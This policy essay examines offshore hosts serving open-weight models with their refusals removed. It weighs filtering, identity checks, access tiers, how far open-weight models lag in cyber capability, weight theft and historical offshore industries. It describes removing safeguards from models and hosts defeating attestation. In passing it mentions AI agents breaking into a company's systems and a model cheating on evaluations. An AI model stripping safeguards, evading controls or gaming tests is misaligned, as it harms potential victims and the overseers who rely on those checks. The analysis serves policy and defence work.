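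Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that a major provider already uses in production. But a tool that a company uses to catch fraud or bill its customers may not be reliable enough for a regulator or resistant to someone determined to defeat it.

Ansari therefore also considered who might try to defeat each control, distinguishing three levels of capability and four roles: the developer, the company that serves the model, the user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it. The review's favourable ratings hold only if the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. No control was adequate against a highly capable state serving a model itself.

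Larkfield is not such a state, but it doesn't cooperate. Most controls on inference need the host to install something, leave it running and report honestly. An uncooperative host can lie about which model it is serving or interfere with attestation, a technical proof of what software a machine is running. Retraining can also remove any safeguards inside the model. Controls outside the model can survive retraining if they belong to a separate platform, but Larkfield runs its own platform.

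So the fifteen controls would be most useful against hosts that would cooperate under legal pressure. Abliteration is a plausible example because it has a known address and is interested in business customers.

The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty controls, chosen at random, and agreed exactly on five but was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. If the second rater had been equally strict about the rest, about six of the twenty ratings would have dropped by a step, perhaps including some of the fifteen, but seven controls are too few to tell whether that would have happened. The evidence also comes from major commercial providers, so the readiness ratings may be too high for a small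 host with a few rented machines.

### Should hosts have to filter and identify their customers?

The Combating Terrorism Center wants legal obligations to extend to companies that provide inference. Such a law could require every host of a powerful model to filter for serious cyber and biological misuse and to check who its customers are. It wouldn't have to make hosts restore the refusals that Abliteration removes, so customers could still get satire, protest flyers and violent fiction. That would address much of Weidmann's complaint about companies deciding what AI may say.

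Filtering would add only modestly to the computation. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so if Larkfield's model uses 40 billion parameters at a time, a one-billion-parameter filter that reads the same text would add about 2.5 percent to the computation. Identity checks are also affordable. At an assumed price of $2 each, checking all 20,000 subscribers would cost $40,000, or about half a percent of a year's revenue.

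False alarms could cost much more. Suppose Larkfield's subscribers send 200,000 requests a day, two of them dangerous, and the filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 200. That would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Having someone review each one for five minutes, at $30 an hour, would cost $2,500 a day, or about $910,000 a year, an eighth of Larkfield's revenue. The company could save this money by blocking every flagged request automatically, but then its customers would have the same complaint that biologists and security specialists made about Fable 5.

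Filtering makes more sense for biology than for cybersecurity. Few of Larkfield's customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so a narrow filter would inconvenience only a small group, and a mistake in this area could kill a great many people. However, the evidence that current models help novices in the laboratory is weak. In cybersecurity, a large share of legitimate customers want the material that a filter would block. An identity check could do more there, because a customer who has given a real name has more to lose by attacking a hospital. But the check would not prove that the customer owns the network it is testing, and a criminal may use a stolen identity.

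Identity checks are most troubling when the host also keeps conversations. The host then has a list of named people and everything they asked, which would endanger dissidents if a government obtained it. A law could reduce this danger by letting an outside company confirm a customer's identity without passing on the documents. Hosts could filter conversations automatically and keep only flagged exchanges, for a short time. The law could also limit identity checks to customers who want help with advanced hacking or biology and leave everyone else anonymous. I think this last version is the most defensible because it puts the least burden on people who only want to write or argue.

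Confidential computing usually hides a customer's data from the compute provider but still lets the host read and filter requests, so it complicates the provider's enforcement more than the host's filtering. Some hosts may also make requests unreadable to themselves, which a law firm or hospital might pay for. A filter could still run inside the protected hardware, and an inspector could use attestation to confirm that it was running without seeing any conversations. But even once this technology matures, a host like Larkfield would adopt it only if required to as a condition of renting the chips.

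Compute providers would have to check that hosts filter. A law could require them to rent large machines only to hosts that promise to do so, and to test those hosts occasionally with sample requests. This would be far less intrusive than reading customers' traffic, but it could also make providers too cautious. If they are fined for keeping bad customers but face no penalty for dropping good ones, they may close the accounts of safety researchers and small developers with unusual models, because investigating those accounts would cost more than they bring in.

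American law could impose such a duty on American providers at home and abroad. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies have a large share of foreign data centres, so a host would lose many possible suppliers. To reach the other suppliers, Washington would have to depend on export licences, other governments or checks built into the chips under a treaty. A locally owned data centre with enough chips already installed could ignore the duty for years, and Larkfield would need only sixteen chips.

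## What happens to developers' access controls?

Larkfield can rent sixteen chips and download GLM-5.3, but it can't download GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI keeps that model's weights on its own servers and decides who may use the model and for what. Those decisions protect the public only while the people OpenAI turns away can't get a similarly capable model elsewhere.

### How structured access works

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described structured access as an emerging alternative to open distribution, in which people use an AI system at arm's length, on terms the developer sets. The developer has to restrict what users do with the system and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the software. Shevlane thought this worked best through the cloud, where users never receive the software.

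In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a copy on 4chan. That one leak let people get the model without being vetted, however carefully Meta had vetted the applicants.

By 2026 the leading developers had divided their customers into tiers. Anthropic offers one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1, which has strict safeguards and is open to the public, and Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to organisations Anthropic has approved. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra widely but keeps its full cyber capabilities for a small group. OpenAI's internal rules rank a model's cyber risk as High or Critical, and SiliconANGLE reported in August that Astra was the first model for which the company could not rule out Critical. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models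 that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Some controls depend on who or where the customer is. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify a representative's government ID before they can use some of its models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned by companies from places it doesn't serve, such as China. A Chinese company therefore can't qualify by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

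All these controls depend on the developer being the only source of the capability. This is no longer true if someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model or steals the developer's weights. It remains true for a while if open-weight models lag behind, and it is still true when someone only resells access.

### When an open-weight model is just as good

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build complete cyber exploits without human help. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7 percent) (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be due to chance.

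Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. But by reporting this result, it also concedes that a free download roughly matches a model it had considered too risky to sell to the public. Keeping Mythos Preview from attackers now does little to limit their ability to develop exploits.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is also capable. Starting from public information about two software flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, it combined them into an exploit in eight hours. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

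The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes independent tests that the evaluation firm Vals ran on simulated company networks. A DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in tokens, while one with GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cost $17 to $46. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the price gives defenders a strong reason to choose open-weight models. If he is right, strict registration could drive away some of OpenAI's honest customers while barely slowing attackers.

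These tests cover only part of what the best closed models can do, though. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route through it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier in the year, always failed.

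Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds three caveats: the Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. If open-weight models can't yet carry out such an attack, OpenAI's controls still keep a valuable capability from attackers.

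### How far behind are open-weight models?

When open-weight models lag, a developer's controls buy time:

time bought ≈ lag + time to modify the new open-weight model + time to put it online

The last two terms are small. The Financial Times altered Llama 3.3 in minutes, and Abliteration was apparently selling its version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash within six days. With a lag of four months, or about 122 days, six more days would be less than 5 percent of the total.

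Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model with the same score as a new open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's estimates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) also give general figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only cyber skills.

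| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | General capability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General capability, one model | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

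AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models. In 2025 it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the gap appeared to be shrinking. Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 gives no sign that this has continued, but the comparison is rough because the two groups use different tests.

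A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index yaroslavvb used, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Epoch AI found that the average gap of four months corresponded to 8 points on its own index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

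The lag can also be expressed as the length of task a model can handle. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's estimate from February that this length, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. At that rate the best closed model can handle tasks longer than the best open-weight model can by a factor of:

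2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 with a lag of four months

2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8 with a lag of seven months

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten that trend, so the factor may be larger now.

The market for hosts like Larkfield may also be temporary for any given capability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, customers would need a host for at most another five to eight months before they could run a similar model at home. Epoch's estimate is more than a year old and covers general capability, so it may take longer before home computers can run models capable of long cyberattacks.

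### A test of the estimate

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one should do the same between August and November.

Kimi K3 did it in July. UK AISI and CAISI published the result on 23 July. At the time, Moonshot AI offered the model only as a service but planned to publish its weights by 27 July. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published them under a custom licence. By this simple test, the estimate erred slightly in favour of the developers of closed models.

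Kimi K3 showed that an open-weight model could carry out the attack, but it succeeded in only one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts in results AISI published in May. AISI bases its lag estimates on average performance, and by that measure Kimi K3 was well short of the best American models.

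How much reliability matters depends on the target. If an attacker can keep trying and each attempt has a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2, a similar but weaker model, costs $46, so ten runs would cost $460. On a real network, however, the early failures might set off alarms.

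Going by Anthropic's exploit tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in August, at the start of the predicted window. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it also succeeded at some multistage attacks in Irregular's evaluation. But Epoch AI's broader cyber index puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models, which places it level with those of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and weaker at other parts of an attack.

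A lag of four to seven months therefore seems a reasonable basis for planning, as long as defenders expect the first successes to come early. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so that lag would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects one during 2027. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps of 2026. The lag would also grow if Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek all stopped publishing their weights.

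### When someone steals the weights

Theft removes the lag entirely. A thief with a copy of GPT-6 Astra would have OpenAI's best capabilities on the first day.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, provides the usual way to describe protection against theft. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's systems and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who go after easy targets, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 routine operations by leading states, and SL5 those states' highest-priority operations. The researchers thought no company could reach SL5 without government help.

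Companies have generally promised less security than the upper levels require. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter measures for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. These were meant to stop most criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Even if the companies kept these commitments perfectly, the best-funded thieves would still have a real chance of stealing a model.

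One of Anthropic's measures makes use of the size of the weights. It limits how fast data can leave the systems where they are stored, so a thief needs longer to copy them and the company has longer to notice. Suppose a thief can send out only 10 million bits a second from a file as large as Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes:

(1.56 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 14 days

An insider who carries out a storage drive avoids the limit altogether.

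A stolen model would be a riskier product for Larkfield than GLM-5.3. Removing an open-weight model's refusals is legal in most places, but selling access to stolen trade secrets is a crime in many countries. A prosecutor could therefore more easily seek extradition or persuade a data centre to close Larkfield's account. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them for its own hackers. A public service would more likely come from a criminal group that doesn't expect to be arrested.

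### When someone resells access

Resold access still runs through the developer's servers, so the risk depends on how much the reseller's customers can do before the developer closes the accounts.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending more than 16 million requests to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies, and it said commercial resellers had supplied some of the access. On average each account sent fewer than 700 requests, so no single account needed to stand out. Anthropic caught the accounts, but only after a very large number of requests had gone through.

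The accounts were allegedly used for distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. If the accusation is true, closing them stopped further copying but could not take back the answers already collected. Distillation may also shorten the lag for open-weight models, although nobody has established by how much. Failing to stop resale can therefore make access controls less effective against everyone else.

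Detection works better against ordinary crime. In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the British defence think tank RUSI reports that in July OpenAI disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. RUSI adds that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. That may be largely because OpenAI and Anthropic look for criminals among their own customers and publish what they find, while nobody can do the same for copies of GLM-5.3.

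### What can a developer do before publishing weights?

The developer of an open-weight model has to act before release. It can begin by testing the model with its safeguards removed, because somebody will soon remove them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss in 2025 to be as good as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. This version was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High level of risk, so the company published gpt-oss's weights. This is a much better test than asking the ordinary version for dangerous help and counting its refusals. Its main weakness is that outsiders have years to find better methods.

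Z.AI first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with them. The partners could look for flaws before everyone else, but Anthropic's partners had months to do so. The evaluation also doesn't seem to have led to effective safeguards, since Fasano and colleagues got past them easily.

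Developers can reduce what their access controls need to protect by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The models performed normally on unrelated subjects and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing material. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

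The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a host could undo some of the protection by attaching a search tool. The protection might also fail if a host retrained a model on a billion tokens, as in the earlier Larkfield example, which is well beyond what the researchers tried. Larger models may also learn the missing material faster.

Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove detailed virology and still have a good general assistant, but finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing it, and a developer that removed those skills would lose many of its paying customers. If a developer decides that its model's cyber capabilities are too dangerous to publish, its main options are to delay releasing the weights or keep them closed.

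### Vetted access and what the time is good for

Security testers and biologists whose work a public model refuses can seek vetted access instead of using an unrestricted host. Vetted access gives approved customers a less guarded model that stays on the developer's servers. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

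Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was an early user of Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes part of the increase to better methods for directing models and filtering out false reports, rather than to Mythos Preview alone.

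Governments want such access too. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes British trials of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, undertaken partly because tests on artificial networks give only a limited understanding of real ones.

The main objection is that developers decide who counts as a defender. Large software companies are easy to approve. A hospital with two IT workers might never apply, and a freelance tester can't apply from a country the developer doesn't serve. The blogger jyn praises Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, for helping companies, governments and foundations repair software, but notes that both became paid products after the initial funding.

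With open-weight models, no developer controls access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, giving the example of a ransomware gang that can change tactics in a week when a hospital can't.

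His point about speed also applies to patches. Anyone can compare a program before and after a security fix to see what was wrong with it, and AI has made it much easier to turn that knowledge into an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do some of this. Epoch AI found that it could turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

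Suppose a vetted team reports a flaw in May, the software company ships a fix in July, and a capable open-weight model appears in September. A hospital that installs the fix in July is protected before most attackers can exploit the flaw. One that updates its systems every January is exposed from September until January, and attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw.

The NCSC therefore advises organisations to install security fixes within hours. It also recommends removing unnecessary internet connections and keeping tested backups, which help against undiscovered flaws. Some old systems can't be patched at all, and delaying a model's release won't change that. The NCSC advises organisations to replace these systems or take them offline, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

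## What do earlier offshore industries show?

Banks, shipowners and bookmakers moved abroad to escape regulation long before companies sold access to language models. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicted that AI companies would do the same. Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst for New York State, thinks money laundering is a neglected comparison in discussions of how to control AI, where people often compare it with nuclear weapons.

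His example is a firm that wants to use a model without safeguards to write misinformation about a neighbouring country's election and sell it to one of the parties. The firm's own country forbids this. So a holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from an Irish firm, buys training data in a country with weak privacy law and leases a data centre in Brazil. The profits go to a Guernsey shell company, which has no real business of its own.

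Nussbaum also points to flags of convenience. Shipowners avoid taxes and costly rules on safety and working conditions by registering many large ships in small countries such as Panama and Liberia and running them from elsewhere. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can escape regulation with something as enormous and easy to track as a ship, escaping it with software will be easier. He expects governments to make large technology companies police their customers, as banks do, but warns that "it may not work very well".

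The shipping comparison favours the owners less than he suggests, because ships have to enter ports. In 1982, 14 European countries agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports, and their inspectors can detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies. The election firm has a similar weakness, because the party that buys the misinformation is in the country holding the election, where the police can search its offices and bank records. Spreading a firm over several countries hides its owner but adds suppliers that a government can pressure.

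### HavenCo

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs opened HavenCo, an internet host on a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo promised to store data that was illegal in other countries, though it refused spam, hacking and child pornography (Grimmelmann, 2012, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*).

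HavenCo gained permissive laws by moving to Sealand. The company's founders predicted that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year, but they attracted only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites.

HavenCo still depended on the mainland for almost everything else. The company that provided service over its cable to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The satellite link HavenCo used instead carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. Hosting on Sealand cost roughly ten times as much as hosting on land. Gambling companies had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and then usually rented servers there too. Ryan Lackey, one of HavenCo's founders, concluded that "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc."

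A slow connection would trouble a language-model host much less, because text takes up so little space. At about four bytes a token, HavenCo's satellite link could have carried:

128,000 ÷ (8 × 4) = 4,000 tokens a second

Ignoring encryption overhead, that is enough for 100 people to each receive 40 tokens a second. Larkfield would have more trouble with the banks, which were Lackey's other problem.

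HavenCo closed without being forced to by any foreign court or navy. The company had promised Sealand's ruling family large payments that assumed large profits. In 2002 the family turned down a customer who wanted to stream films, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand, and that November the family took over the company. Lackey says the family broke the takeover agreement within days and shut him out, but Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes his account. HavenCo's website disappeared in 2008.

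Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because Sealand had too little law rather than too much. Sealand had no institutions that could protect the company from the people who ran the territory. Uruguay has courts, so Larkfield would face less of this risk than a company that moved to a tiny territory advertising itself as a haven for AI.

Most of HavenCo's expected customers had better options. The Tibetan government in exile, the only client HavenCo publicly confirmed, later used a host in Arkansas, where American free-speech law protected it well enough. Professional criminals could rent ordinary servers with stolen credit cards. People who wanted to pirate music did so from home through file-sharing networks such as Napster. An unrestricted model host abroad would face similar competition from Abliteration in California and from models people run on their own computers.

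### Hosting companies that shelter criminals

"Bulletproof" hosts rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints from victims and the police. Unlike HavenCo, they have found plenty of customers. Two of the best known, Media Land and Aeza Group, are based in St Petersburg. Being in Russia makes it hard for Western police to arrest their owners, but they are still subject to Russian law. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Russian authorities arrested two of Aeza's three main owners over an online drug market that Aeza hosted.

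Much of what these companies need is outside Russia. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Media Land also had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. Aeza used a British branch to lease internet addresses to criminals.

In 2025 the United States sanctioned three such hosts: ZServers in February, Aeza in July and Media Land in November. Britain and Australia joined the action against Media Land. American sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with it or any company it owns at least half of. The Treasury can fine people who break the ban unknowingly, so American banks and data centres have good reason to check who they are dealing with.

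After the July sanctions, Aeza changed its brand and moved to new infrastructure, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. It used Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, to evade the sanctions. In November the United States sanctioned Hypercore, along with front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan.

Advance warning helped another host. Stark Industries, an internet provider linked to Russian cyberattacks, was part of a business that the EU sanctioned in May 2025. News of the decision leaked nearly two weeks early, and in that time Stark's network passed to a Dutch company, WorkTitans, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). A year later Dutch investigators arrested the two men who controlled WorkTitans and seized more than 800 servers. One of the men, Andrey Nesterenko, says the transfer took place before the sanctions and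 was not an attempt to evade them.

Identity checks have not always stopped such businesses from renting servers. First VPN, a service that hid the origin of ransomware attacks, operated from 2014 until police dismantled it in May 2026. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026) cites the Treasury's claim that First VPN's administrator used false names to rent from companies that might otherwise have turned him away. Know-your-customer checks for compute would also have to deal with false names.

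Seizing servers does more immediate damage than sanctions when police can reach them. In October 2026 the FBI seized the main web address of a host called Virtualine, and police took dozens of its physical servers from a data centre in Limburg. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* reports that they also obtained information on more than 3,000 customers. Police had announced no arrests. Losing the customer information could frighten customers away from similar services, although criminals often give false details.

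Within hours of the FBI's seizure, the bulletproof host Virtualine posted an open letter saying it could rebrand and carry on, perhaps in a day or less. The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network numbers, which identify them to the rest of the internet, in the previous 12 months. But Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) also cites an official warning that a host can get a new number in two to five business days. So Silent Push's count shows that such hosts are often disrupted, but not how many stayed closed.

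The United States could try to sanction Larkfield if customers used its model in serious cyberattacks. The Treasury sanctioned Aeza under an order that covers people who are complicit in such attacks or contribute to them indirectly. Larkfield would be a harder case because many of its subscribers would be doing nothing wrong, whereas Aeza allegedly served well-known criminal groups.

### Offshore gambling

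Online bookmakers gained far more from moving abroad than HavenCo did, because Americans wanted to place bets that American law largely prohibited. From the mid-1990s, companies in places such as Antigua took these bets under local licences. They still usually needed American banks and card networks to collect money from their American customers.

Prosecutors first charged individuals. Jay Cohen, an American who had helped found the Antiguan bookmaker World Sports Exchange, returned home to contest the charges. A jury convicted him in 2000 under a 1961 law against taking bets over the telephone or other wires, but his company stayed in business for years. Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization that the United States was discriminating against its gambling services. The organisation's appeal body largely agreed in 2005, but the United States did not open its market.

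At the end of September 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept most kinds of payment for illegal online bets. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules making banks and card companies block such payments. The banks and card companies had until June 2010 to comply, but some of the largest gambling firms left the American market immediately. PartyGaming, which was based in Gibraltar and listed on the London Stock Exchange, stopped taking bets from Americans and lost more than half its market value in a day. In January 2007 American authorities arrested the founders of Neteller, an Isle of Man company that many gamblers used for payments, and Neteller left the American market too.

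Privately owned companies were more willing to keep serving Americans. PokerStars, also on the Isle of Man, and its rival Full Tilt Poker did so until April 2011, when prosecutors charged their founders and seized the sites' web addresses. The prosecutors alleged that the companies had disguised gamblers' payments as purchases from fake online shops, including sellers of jewellery and golf balls. PokerStars stopped offering real-money games to Americans and agreed in 2012 to pay $731 million to settle the government's civil case. Other offshore sites continued to take American bets, often in cryptocurrency.

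So payment controls worked on the largest companies, though removing PokerStars took more than four years. They would probably work less well against Larkfield. A gambler deposits money and expects to get winnings back, so both the customer and the site need a reliable payment system. Larkfield's subscribers pay $30 a month and don't expect any money back. They would lose at most a month's fee if the company disappeared, so using an unfamiliar payment method is less risky for them.

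The 2006 gambling act applies to bets that other federal or state laws already forbid. No general American law forbids selling access to an unrestricted model, so before copying the act for Larkfield, Congress would have to decide which AI services were illegal. Banks would then need a way to distinguish those services from ordinary chatbots.

### Money laundering and blacklists

Blacklists put pressure on the country that shelters a business as well as on the business itself. The best-known lists come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. The FATF sets standards against money laundering, such as requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. It cannot fine a country that ignores them, but in June 2000 it published the names of 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative. Its members told their banks to take special care when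 doing business with these places.

Nauru, a Pacific island with about ten thousand people, was on the FATF's list. It had licensed around 400 shell banks, which had no real offices or staff there. These banks gave their owners secrecy, but they needed accounts at real banks abroad to move dollars. In October 2001 the United States forbade its banks to hold accounts for foreign shell banks, and in December the FATF called for further measures against Nauru. Nauru eventually abolished its shell banks, and the FATF took it off the list in 2005. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama had changed their laws much sooner and got off the list within a year.

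The FATF now has a "grey list" for countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses and a "black list" for the worst cases. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's inflows of foreign money by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the black list, presumably because they were already so isolated that being listed could do them little further harm.

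Better laws have not ended money laundering. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Company secrecy has survived too. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that help people set up companies, in 182 countries. In nearly half the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification. Firms in traditional tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

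This supports Nussbaum's argument that American states such as Delaware and South Dakota attract business in much the same way as offshore havens. Abliteration likewise found California permissive enough.

Uruguay would have little reason to defend Larkfield if other governments threatened to blacklist the country. If Larkfield made a profit of $2 million and paid tax at 25 percent, Uruguay would receive $500,000 a year. Even a slight loss of foreign investment would cost the country much more. But governments would first need to agree that serving unrestricted models is unacceptable.

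### How far does the comparison hold?

A model host depends on hardware that the earlier industries didn't need. A casino or a phishing site can run on an ordinary server, and a shell company needs no server. Larkfield needs at least sixteen advanced chips, and relatively few companies can rent them out. If the Malaysian data centre closed Larkfield's account, Larkfield would have more trouble finding a replacement than Virtualine did.

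Larkfield's losses would depend on how long it was offline. It earns about $20,000 a day, so a week without service would cost it about $138,000 if it had to refund its subscribers. Waiting three months for new chips would cost $1.8 million, and many subscribers would probably leave.

But sixteen chips would cost only $560,000 at an assumed price of $35,000 each, slightly less than Larkfield earns in a month. If Larkfield bought them, it would no longer depend on a compute provider, so checks on people who rent chips would not affect it. Chip controls are therefore a greater obstacle to a new host with little money than to one that already has thousands of subscribers.

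Copying favours the host. Sanctions on a bank freeze money that the bank can't replace, but police who seize Larkfield's servers don't deprive it of its model. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, downloading a model as large as Kimi K3 again would take:

(1.56 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours

In a seizure, Larkfield would still lose any hardware it owned, and its customer records might be exposed. A host that kept no records would avoid that exposure.

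The comparison with banking fails for models run at home. People can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, but they usually need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money, whereas someone who runs a small model at home can use its answers without anyone's help. Napster is a closer comparison because it let people do at home what they might otherwise have paid a data haven to do, though the largest models still don't fit on home computers.

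Nussbaum is probably right that some offshore hosts would survive enforcement. The earlier cases give less reason to expect a large industry. Offshore gambling grew large because a rich country banned something that millions of people wanted and could not easily get at home. Unrestricted models don't yet meet that condition, because Americans can buy access to one from California and download thousands more for free.

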